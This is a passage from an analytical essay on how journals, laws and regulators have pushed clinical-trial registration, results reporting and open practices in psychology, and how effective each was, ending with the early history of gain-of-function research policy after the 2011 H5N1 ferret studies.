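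Congress passed a law in 1997 that required sponsors to register certain drug trials for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the National Library of Medicine opened the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. *Legislation for trial registration and data transparency* reports that many sponsors still did not register their trials.

Scandals in 2004 increased political pressure for trial registration. New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, and Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of heart risks. That October, members of Congress introduced bills to make registration compulsory for all trials, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. The bills did not pass, according to MDedge. *Registering transparency* quotes the medical editor Drummond Rennie, who wrote that registration had gone from "ignored" to "irresistible".

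### The editors' rule

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose 11 member journals included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced a registration requirement in *Clinical Trial Registration*. The journals would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if its sponsor had registered it by the time enrolment began. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. The editors exempted early studies of toxicity and of how the body processes a drug. Each entry had to state the hypothesis, the outcomes, the planned number of patients and the source of funding.

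Companies and researchers resisted at first because they feared extra work and a loss of competitive advantage, as Bhatt (2008) recalls in *Registration of clinical trials*. But between 20 May and 11 October 2005, the number of studies on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, broke down the trials of treatments by who had registered them:

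| Registered by | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| All trials of treatments | 11,025 | 19,355 |

The lawsuits and the threat of regulation may have made companies more willing to register trials, but the journals almost certainly caused most of the increase. Registrations spiked in the weeks around the journals' deadline of 13 September 2005. Company registrations of trials that the 1997 law did not cover also rose, from 77 to 1,348. *Calcium Supplementation Increases Blood Creatinine Concentration in a Randomized Controlled Trial* reports a trial that received its first ethics approval in August 2003 but was registered on 7 September 2005, six days before the deadline, because its investigators had only then learned that they could register it.

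The decision rule from the first section explains this well. Filling in a form takes little effort, so c is low. An editor can look up an entry and its date in minutes, so p can be close to 1. The penalty is large because researchers need leading journals for their careers and companies need them to persuade doctors. Sponsors must also register before they know how a trial will turn out, so a company that wants to publish its successes has to register its eventual failures as well.

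Zarin and colleagues could not calculate an adoption rate because nobody knew how many trials existed, but they could examine the quality of the entries, which varied widely. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 drug trials gave no specific drug name. That month the editors complained in *Update on Trials Registration* (2005) about companies that wrote "investigational drug" instead, and said they would treat such entries as inadequate. By October, only 1 of Merck's 184 entries lacked a specific drug name.

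Companies disclosed less about outcomes, leaving the primary outcome blank in 24 percent of the trials they registered over the summer. Of 657 completed primary-outcome entries from the ten largest drug companies, only 31 percent gave both a specific measure and a time, such as deaths from any cause at 30 days. Another 17 percent were as vague as "clinical response", which lets a company choose a favourable measure later.

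### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence that registration changed results is Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered before publication. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so unpublished failures could not easily distort the comparison.

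Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to present that as the main result, they could have reported success in about half of the trials, close to the old rate. This is consistent with registration having stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results, but it doesn't show that earlier researchers had done so.

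The design is weak because registration arrived around 2000 alongside other changes that could have affected the results. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some rival explanations. For example, the share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60 percent before and 64 percent after), so the later results can't be explained by a shift to comparing new drugs with effective existing ones, which are harder to beat. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

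Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes, about half of the early ones found a benefit, compared with one of roughly 20 later on. The drop therefore isn't explained by a change in what was measured, although ten of the 17 early successes were improvements in measurements such as blood pressure or artery width, and most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes instead.

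A more serious problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many must have registered when they were well under way. Registering late could still restrain researchers who had not yet seen their results, but it is a weaker commitment than the editors later demanded. The 8 percent figure may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28 percent, favoured the treatment.

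Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline from 57 to 8 percent. Registration probably contributed, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### Late entries and changed outcomes

Researchers can give an editor a registration number without achieving the purpose of registration, for example by registering late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, around a decade after the editors' rule. Only 64 percent had been registered before they began. Some journals openly accept late registration. The trial in *Comparing different techniques of uterine artery occlusion during laparoscopic myomectomy* had ethics approval in October 2024, but its researchers did not submit it to the register until December 2025. They say they changed no outcomes after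 enrolment began. That may well be true, but no one can confirm it from the register.

Researchers can also register a trial on time and then report different outcomes from the ones they registered. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes specified in advance. They found 58 with discrepancies that needed correcting and wrote to the journals about each one, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. Editors had mostly checked that a registry entry existed, which takes much less work than comparing the entry with the manuscript. PLOS ONE's animal checklist, described in the first section, failed for much the same reason.

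### The American duty to post results

Journals cannot put pressure on a sponsor that never submits a paper. A sponsor whose drug has failed may not want to publish, so an editor's refusal would do it no harm. Registration lets others see that the results are missing, but it does not force the sponsor to publish them.

Congress tried to close this gap in 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act, which the FDA enforces. It requires sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion, whether or not they publish a paper. A detailed rule took effect in 2017, and the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science dates the law's practical start to January 2018 in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials that were due to report. About 41 percent had posted results on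 time, and 64 percent had posted them at all.

The FDA (2026) found that 29.6 percent of trials that the law very probably covered had no results on the register. This may be a slight improvement on the 36 percent in 2020. But the FDA did not disclose the period it examined (King & Spalding, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2026), so the two figures may not be comparable.

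The legal penalties for failing to report include public notices, fines of up to $10,000 per proceeding and the loss of federal grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. A sponsor that still doesn't report can be fined further for each day of delay. The FDA has hardly used these powers. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary warnings between 2013 and April 2026, and 8 formal notices since 2021. The agency seems never to have collected a fine. When campaigners petitioned for fines, it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to promise penalties, citing its discretion (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

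On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. A basic $10,000 fine for each of the eight formal notices would have averaged about $27 per trial. That is far less than the cost of the staff time needed to prepare results, and the actual expected fine has been lower still. Many sponsors report anyway, perhaps because they care about their reputation or don't want to provoke the FDA. The agency has continued to write to individual sponsors. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

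American law also has limited reach abroad. In October 2020, thirty British universities had not posted results for 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had been completed more than 395 days earlier. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that American law required results for only four of these trials, though a court ruling that year had extended the law to older trials and probably raised the number.

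### The same pattern in Europe

By 2018, sponsors had reported results for only about half of the 7,274 trials with results due on the EU's older register, and companies had reported more often than universities, according to Citeline's *Pharma 'Doing The Right Thing By Patients,' Major Trial Transparency Study Finds*. Under a stricter regulation that took effect in 2022, sponsors must post results on a new register, the Clinical Trials Information System, generally within a year of finishing a trial.

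Bruckner led the first study of compliance with the new rules, summarised in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Of the first 234 trials due to report, 116 had done so on time, 20 were late and 98 had not made substantive results public. The team also found 47 supposed results documents that left out the number of participants, data on a primary outcome, or both. But the registry held over 99 percent of the expected registration data for the same trials, STAT reported in *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results*.

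This contrast suggests that the timing of a demand matters more than whether a journal or a government makes it. European sponsors enter their registration data when they apply for permission to run a trial, so regulators can withhold that permission if the data are missing. By the time results are due, the trial is over, and regulators can only penalize sponsors who fail to report them.

The European Medicines Agency now publishes its own count, in which under 10 percent of due trials are missing results. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, notes that an accurate count requires knowing which sponsors have received deadline extensions. Regulators don't appear to check whether the documents contain what the law requires, so a nearly empty file may count as a result. Some sponsors have probably submitted overdue results since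 the spring.

The agency has added email reminders and made it easier for national regulators, who enforce the law, to find overdue trials. A few months earlier, one regulator had told Bruckner's group that it could not identify these trials. Sponsors who ignore the reminders still don't seem to receive a formal warning letter.

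## Preregistration, open data and registered reports in psychology

Psychologists began registering studies later than medical researchers did, and mostly without a rule like the medical editors'. To preregister a study, researchers publicly record its hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Since the early 2010s, reformers have promoted preregistration alongside open data and registered reports, which are papers that a journal accepts before the results exist. Like the ARRIVE guidelines for animal research, these practices guard against false findings more than against accidents. Journals that required authors to share data have usually gotten them to do it, but most psychology journals have required very little. In 2022, only about 7 percent of psychology articles had a preregistration that a reader could open.

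### The replication crisis

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that appeared to show that people could sense future events. Few colleagues believed the conclusion, but Bem had used the field's ordinary methods. Later that year Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed in *False-positive psychology* (2011) how easily those methods could produce false results. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong no more than 5 percent of the time. The 5 percent limit holds only if they choose one analysis in advance and keep to it.

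The three psychologists simulated researchers who took four common liberties: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants when the first results were disappointing, adjusting for sex, and dropping one of three experimental conditions. Each liberty alone raised the false-positive rate to roughly 8 to 13 percent. All four together raised it to about 60 percent, which the psychologists considered possibly conservative, according to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021). The simulation shows how much flexible analysis can raise the false-positive rate, but not how often psychologists took all four liberties.

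Journals made the problem worse by preferring positive results. Suppose psychologists test 100 ideas, 20 of them correct, in studies that detect a real effect half the time. With honest analysis, they get 10 true positives from the correct ideas and 4 false positives from the 80 wrong ones. If journals print only the positive results, 4 of the 14 published findings are false, or 29 percent. If the researchers take all four liberties, they might detect all 20 real effects but also report 48 that don't exist, and about 71 percent of the published findings would be false.

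More than 250 psychologists in the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals to see how well published findings held up. They reported in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) that 97 percent of the original studies had found a significant result, compared with 36 percent of the replications. The effects in the replications were also about half as large. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, because the second study may miss a real effect or differ from the first in an important way. But the replications generally had large enough samples to detect effects of the original size, so chance probably explains only a little of the gap.

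### Preregistration

Preregistration limits flexible analysis by creating a record that readers can compare with the finished paper. A psychologist writes down the hypothesis, the number of participants, the main measure and the statistical test, then posts the time-stamped document on a public website. The most popular sites are AsPredicted, which Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn set up, and the Open Science Framework. The framework belongs to the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit co-founded by the psychologist Brian Nosek, who led the 2015 replication project.

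Preregistration came to psychology from clinical trials. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes how community groups campaigned for open practices before major scientific organisations adopted policies on them. So preregistration first spread through papers and free websites, and no gatekeeper penalised psychologists who ignored it. They had some reason to ignore it, since researchers who preregistered gave up the chance to rescue a disappointing study, while rivals who didn't preregister could still do so.

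### Badges at *Psychological Science*

According to the Association for Psychological Science, Eric Eich, the editor of its journal *Psychological Science*, proposed rewarding open practices with badges, and the journal began awarding them in January 2014. Authors who placed their data in a public repository received a small symbol at the top of their article. Other badges recognised open materials and preregistration. In the decision rule from the first section, a badge adds a little to b, the benefit of complying, and imposes no penalty on anyone who declines.

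*Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared 838 articles in *Psychological Science* with 1,640 in four psychology journals that offered no badges. The table shows the average share of articles that reported open data.

| | 2012–2013 | January 2014 to May 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Science* | 2.5% | 22.8% |
| Four comparison journals | 3.3% | 2.1% |

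By the first half of 2015, the share of articles reporting open data at *Psychological Science* had reached 39.4 percent. Kidwell and colleagues also tried to open the data files. In the comparison journals, 37 articles listed data as available on a website or in a repository, but the team could find the data for only 15 and judged only 6 of the datasets complete. All 46 articles with a data badge had data at the stated location, and 38 of those datasets looked complete.

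The badges may deserve only part of the credit. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* repeats Hilda Bastian's criticism that *Psychological Science* introduced four other changes in 2014. Practices that earned no badge improved too. *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* found that the share of the journal's studies explaining how researchers chose their sample size rose from 5 to 43 percent between 2013 and 2015. Psychologists who already shared data may also have begun sending more papers to a journal that rewarded sharing. Several members of Kidwell's team worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes the badges, although the team preregistered the study and shared its own data.

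A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. In *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) emailed authors whose papers were under review at a medical journal. They told half of them, chosen at random, that they could earn a badge by sharing their data. In that group, 2 of 57 papers shared data, compared with 2 of 54 in the group not told about badges.

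The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. But if the offer had raised sharing to the level *Psychological Science* reached in early 2015, about 22 of the 57 papers would have shared data. Medical researchers often have to protect patients' privacy, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely explanation is that badges work best when an editor is already pressing for openness and authors want to be seen as open, conditions that are mostly missing when a badge is offered by email.

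APS reports that the share of *Psychological Science* articles with at least one badge rose from 20 percent in 2014 to 83 percent in 2021. The preregistration badge spread more slowly, from no articles in 2014 to more than four in ten in 2021. Open files did not always let readers reproduce the results. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes a check of 25 early articles with data badges. The checkers reproduced the numbers in nine without help and in six more with the authors' help. They could not fully reproduce the other ten, mainly because the articles described the analysis unclearly.

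### Requiring data instead of encouraging it

In 2015 Nosek and other researchers published the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, which set out eight standards for journals on topics such as data, materials and preregistration. Journals can choose which standards to adopt, and each has three levels. At the first level for data, authors only have to say whether their data are available. At the second, they must share the data unless they have a good reason not to. At the third, somebody also checks that the data reproduce the results.

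More than 5,000 journals have signed the TOP guidelines, as Rowhani-Farid and colleagues note, but signing does not commit a journal to any level. *Psychological Science* started at the first level. *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 90 psychology journals, most of which had no explicit policy on a range of open practices.

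The choice of level matters a great deal, judging by a comparison from genetics. In *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013) looked for the data behind papers that all used the same program to analyse genetic differences between populations, and sorted the papers by journal policy.

| Journal's policy on data | Papers | Data online |
|---|---|---|
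| No policy | 88 | 3 (3%) |
| Recommends sharing | 89 | 10 (11%) |
| Requires sharing | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| Requires sharing and a statement of where the data are | 35 | 34 (97%) |

Recommending that researchers share their data made no statistically significant difference, even at PLOS ONE, whose policy was more than 1,000 words long. The data availability statement seems to matter because an editor can quickly check whether it names a database and an entry number, much as medical editors can look up a trial's registration.

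Only four journals required sharing, and two of them asked for the statement, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The journals also differed in prestige, but that can't explain the sudden change at three of the four, where none of 27 eligible papers had archived its data in 2010, the year before the rule. Vines also had an interest in the result because he worked in the editorial office of *Molecular Ecology*, one of the two journals with the strictest policy. This probably matters little, since the count is simple.

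Asking authors for data after publication works less well. Vines and colleagues emailed requests for the data behind 57 papers and got it for 34, but upset some authors. They cite an earlier attempt in psychology, in which researchers requested the data behind 141 articles and had received only 26 percent of the datasets after six months.

Requirements seem to work in psychology too. The journal *Cognition* began requiring open data in 2015. In *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (2018), Tom Hardwicke and colleagues found that the share of its articles saying data were available rose from 25 to 78 percent, though many of the datasets were not usable. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Miske, Abatayo and colleagues sought the data behind 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and obtained them for 24 percent. They could at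 least approximately reproduce the results of 88 percent of papers when they had both data and code, but only 38 percent when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. Results were also more reproducible in journals that required authors to share data.

For papers submitted from January 2024, *Psychological Science* stopped offering its three original badges and began requiring open data and materials, with exemptions decided case by case (Psychological Science (2024)). Specialist editors check compliance before final acceptance. Hardwicke, who became one of the journal's senior editors, gives the reason in his slides for the US National Academies: "If transparency is optional, incentives will always favor those who opt out" (Hardwicke, in *Lessons from Psychology*).

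### How common the practices are

*Psychological Science* is unusually committed to open practices, so its figures are a poor guide to the rest of the field. *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*, by Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2021), examined a random sample of 250 psychology articles. The team repeated the exercise with articles from 2022 and added a separate sample from the 50 journals with the highest impact factors. The table counts only items that the team could open.

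| | All journals, 2014–2017 | All journals, 2022 | Prominent journals, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Data | 2% | 14% | 16% |
| Analysis scripts | 1% | 9% | 14% |
| Materials | 10% | 16% | 19% |

These figures are rough because each sample had only about 200 articles. The true rate of preregistration in 2022 could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.5 to 12 percent. Part of the increase also came from medicine. Of the 14 preregistered articles in the general sample for 2022, six were registered on health research registers such as ClinicalTrials.gov, possibly to comply with the medical editors' rule or the law. Only eight, or 4 percent of the sample, were registered on the two websites that psychology's reformers built.

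Use has probably risen since then. Schulz-Hardt (2025) counted empirical articles by psychologists at universities in Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland, and found that the share linking to a preregistration rose from 5 percent in 2020 to 12 percent in 2023.

Psychologists' own accounts make data sharing and preregistration look much more common than Hardwicke's counts do. *Open science practices in five leading journals in the organizational sciences* cites a survey in which about half of the psychologists said they had shared data or code, and a similar number said they had preregistered hypotheses. Both the survey and the counts could be right, because someone who has preregistered one study in ten can truthfully say yes, but only the counts approximate an adoption rate.

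### Registered reports

Even an honest preregistration doesn't stop a journal from rejecting a paper because its hypothesis failed. Registered reports address this by having the editor decide before the experiment whether to accept the paper. The neuroscientist Chris Chambers introduced the format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and other journals copied it.

At Psychological Science, authors first submit the research question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the study could answer it, and can ask for changes before the study begins. If the editor accepts the plan in principle, the authors register it and run the study. Reviewers then check that the authors followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. The journal promises to publish the paper if it passes these checks, whatever the results. Authors can add unplanned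 analyses in a separate section labelled exploratory.

Registered reports change a researcher's incentives more than a badge does. Once a journal has accepted the plan, the author gains little by turning a null result into a positive one and may lose the publication by departing from the plan. The author also gets an early decision in return for the extra work, which makes the format more attractive than plain preregistration.

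In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by late 2018 with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

A little arithmetic shows why 96 percent is hard to believe. If h is the share of hypotheses that are true, and w is the chance that a study detects a true effect, then the expected share of positive results is

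h·w + (1 − h)·0.05

Even if every hypothesis were true and studies detected 90 percent of real effects, only 90 percent of results would be positive. Psychology studies have usually been much less sensitive than that. A rate of 44 percent is easier to explain, because at 90 percent sensitivity it would mean that about 46 percent of the hypotheses were true.

The comparison doesn't prove that the format caused the whole difference. Researchers chose whether to write a registered report, and they may have used the format for ideas they doubted. More than half of the registered reports were replications, often of findings already in question, but even among those testing new ideas, the success rate was only 50 percent. Selection would have to be extreme to explain the rest of the gap, though a randomised comparison would be more convincing.

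### Departing from the plan

Psychologists who preregister their studies often depart from the plan. APS's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* summarises a study of 23 early preregistered papers in *Psychological Science*. All but two departed from their plan, and only one fully disclosed every departure. In a larger sample of 459 preregistered studies, more than half had dropped or added hypotheses. Goldacre and colleagues found similar results when they compared medical trials with their registered outcomes.

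Many departures from a preregistered plan are harmless or even improvements, such as replacing a planned test that turns out not to suit the data. Readers can judge these changes only if the authors disclose them. Plans can also be too vague for readers to tell whether a study followed them. Hardwicke and colleagues could open only four preregistrations from 2014–2017, and none contained an analysis plan, so the researchers who wrote them could still have tried several analyses and reported the best.

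In a survey also reported by APS, 34 psychology journal editors said they compared papers with their preregistered plans only about 65 percent of the time, and 35 percent of the editors said they had no formal way of checking for deviations. Under its old badge scheme, *Psychological Science* gave papers a preregistration badge regardless of how detailed the plan was. The journal now requires authors to say which parts of each study they preregistered and whether they departed from the plan, and recommends a table for explaining the changes.

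Closer checking could discourage preregistration if it applied only to people who preregister. Reviewers can catch departures from a posted plan, but they have no record of failed analyses when a psychologist posts nothing. Simine Vazire, the journal's editor, told APS that reviewers must look just as hard for flexible analysis in papers without a preregistration, because otherwise authors would have a reason not to preregister.

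### Objections to the reforms

Some critics think these practices encourage box-ticking. *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* repeats the complaint that badges can become a goal in themselves. The studies of deviations and the badged datasets that didn't reproduce the published numbers support this criticism. Reformers have mostly responded by adding checks, which is reasonable but gives up the main attraction of badges, that they cost journals almost nothing.

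Critics also object that preregistration suits simple experiments better than exploratory research, in which scientists look for patterns they didn't expect. Reformers reply that researchers may explore as much as they like if they say so, and the guidelines of Psychological Science call a preregistration "a plan, not a prison." This answers the objection in principle, but an openly exploratory paper may still look weaker to reviewers than one that presents the same discovery as a prediction. Researchers who admit that they explored are then at a disadvantage until journals value exploratory work.

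Other critics blame weak theories. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argue that if a theory is too vague to imply a particular prediction, registering the prediction in advance doesn't make a successful test more informative. A psychologist could preregister an arbitrary guess, confirm it in a flawless study and still understand nothing new. They are right that preregistration can't make up for a vague theory, but theorists also need to know which effects are real, and most of the published effects that researchers retested in a 2015 project failed to replicate. Writing a plan may also expose a vague theory, because the author has to say what result would count against it.

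*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023) appeared to be the best evidence yet that the reforms worked. Four laboratories, in a project whose authors included Nosek and Nelson, had made new discoveries using large samples, preregistration and open materials, then repeated one another's studies. They reported that 86 percent of the replications succeeded. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, which embarrassed the reformers themselves. The authors had said that they preregistered all of its analyses, but they had not preregistered the central one about replicability, and the journal concluded that they had chosen some measures and analyses after seeing data.

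The authors said the misstatement was unintentional. Critics found the problem partly by reading planning documents that the team had posted online, so open records helped correct the mistake, though only after peer reviewers had missed it. The retraction removes what had looked like direct evidence that the practices improve replication, but it doesn't show that they fail to do so. The comparison between registered reports and ordinary papers is now a better argument for reform.

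### The replications of 2026 and the "gold standard" order

The largest recent test of published findings came from SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers, 58 of them in psychology. About 49 percent of the papers replicated by the usual test, a significant result in the same direction. Other definitions of success gave rates from 29 to 75 percent. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

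The rise from 36 percent in 2015 to 49 percent in 2026 is not evidence of progress, because SCORE drew on different journals and included fields such as economics and education. Its papers date from 2009 to 2018, when preregistration was still rare, so it mostly measures the literature that the reformers wanted to change. A separate project has so far found that 12 of 15 psychology studies fully or mostly replicated (*What's the next frontier for improving psychological research?*). Fifteen studies are too few to show a trend, and "mostly" is a looser standard than SCORE's main one.

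In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which used the reformers' language and cited the reproducibility crisis and falling public trust. It required federal agencies to hold the science they fund and use to nine criteria, including reproducibility, transparency and openness to negative results. It also put a senior appointee at each agency in charge of handling alleged violations.

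The Center for Open Science had spent over a decade promoting most of these principles, but called their use in the order "counterproductive". Nosek told Brown (2026), in *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust*, that he welcomed the principles but thought the order treated them as a checklist that a study must pass in full before officials may rely on it. Almost no study would pass, so officials could dismiss inconvenient evidence and decide by intuition or ideology, for which the order sets no standard.

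The damage depends on how agencies apply the order, and a fair-minded agency could use the same criteria to improve the research it funds. Government has far more power over researchers than any journal that offers badges. But psychologists have to trust officials to apply the criteria evenly, just as cryptographers had to trust the NSA to ask for secrecy only when it was needed.

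## Gain-of-function research: fifteen years of funding rules

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed less than three weeks before his "gold standard" order, stopped federal funding for some gain-of-function research on dangerous microbes. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties. Most are uncontroversial, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes, but since 2011 scientists have argued about those that make pathogens deadlier or help them spread. The field has since gone through a voluntary halt, a funding pause, two review policies and, in July 2026, a ban on federal funding. Virologists and their critics still disagree about which experiments are too dangerous to do.

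### Bird flu in ferrets

By the end of 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. Almost all of them had caught it from birds, because the virus rarely passed between people. Some flu experts doubted that it could ever spread easily that way, and two NIH-funded teams tried to find out.

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam made a few genetic changes to the H5N1 flu virus and then passed it from one ferret to the next until it could spread through the air to animals in neighbouring cages. Flu affects ferrets much as it affects people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined an altered H5N1 protein with the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and this hybrid also spread between ferrets. None of the ferrets that caught either virus through the air died.

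Harvard Magazine's *Marc Lipsitch says avian flu experiments risk public health* (2014) describes the purpose of this work as better surveillance and vaccine design. If health officials know which mutations help the virus spread between mammals, they can look for those mutations in poultry and start preparing a vaccine earlier. Fouchier, Kawaoka and their supporters also thought they had answered those who considered an H5N1 pandemic impossible.

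The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani were prominent critics. Their reply to Fouchier and Kawaoka, *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, asked whether the experiments offered any public health benefit that safer work could not provide and that outweighed the risk. Researchers can, for example, study a single flu protein without making a live virus that spreads. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted funders to consider what the same money would achieve if spent on safer experiments.

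Lipsitch and Galvani estimated the risk from past accidents. American laboratories at the second-highest level of containment had about two infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years. If ten laboratories worked on such viruses for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If one in ten infections led to widespread transmission, the programme would have about a 2 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied in 2015 with a calculation for his own laboratory, which had extra barriers and vaccinated its staff. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

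These estimates are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong. The critics took their accident rate from laboratories that handled many different microbes, often with fewer precautions than Fouchier's, so it may well overstate the danger of his work. But his figure depends on multiplying the effects of several precautions as if they failed independently, and one careless person can defeat several at once. Nobody has enough experience of such laboratories to support a figure as small as his.

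The benefits are no easier to measure. Lipsitch doubts that laboratory results predict much about wild viruses, because chance plays a large part in evolution and a mutation can have different effects in similar strains. The virologist Felicia Goodrum told PolitiFact that much gain-of-function research has vast benefits and very little risk. Lipsitch and Goodrum may partly be talking about different experiments, since "gain-of-function" covers far more than a few studies of flu in ferrets.

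### The board that changed its mind

Journals already had a policy for papers like these. In February 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals pledged to change or reject a paper if they concluded that its potential harm outweighed its benefits. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the papers this stopped, but the known cases are few. In 2005 *Science* published a paper on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an analysis of how terrorists might poison the milk supply, although the US health department had asked it not to. In 2013 another journal left out the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin. The sequence was published later, after tests showed that existing antitoxin worked against the toxin.

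The pledge left the decision to editors, who had good reason to want a striking paper and little training in judging threats. The government therefore had its own advisers on dual-use research, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Scientists do dual-use research for good ends, but its results could also help someone do harm. The board could advise journals but could not stop them from publishing a paper.

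In December 2011 the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the H5N1 papers without the methods and the list of mutations. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to send the missing details to scientists who needed them. Gregory Breit had run such a system for fission papers in 1940, but he dealt with a small group of physicists in a country preparing for war. In 2012 the people who might need the flu data worked in health agencies around the world, and American officials could find no lawful and practical way to give it only to them.

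When the board met again in March 2012, partial publication was no longer an option, so the members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). They had also seen revised manuscripts, which made it clearer that the viruses had not killed ferrets infected through the air. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him obtain an export licence.

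The board's reversal was reasonable given the choice it faced. But the viruses already existed when the board first saw the papers, so it could only reduce the risk of somebody copying the work, and preventing an accident was up to the funders.

### A voluntary halt and a funding pause

In January 2012, while the board's first request was still in dispute, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop experiments on making H5N1 more transmissible. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that it ended in January 2013 and that the US government released new rules the following month.

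No breach of the moratorium seems to have come to light. Like the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, it was short, covered a narrow set of experiments and had the support of the people who wanted to do them. But it didn't lead to an agreement like the one at Asilomar. The signers had stopped partly to explain the value of their work, and most went back to it without persuading their critics.

The government stepped in again in October 2014, after a summer of safety incidents at its own laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but they made assurances about containment harder to believe. The White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make the viruses behind flu, SARS and MERS more dangerous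 in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause such work voluntarily.

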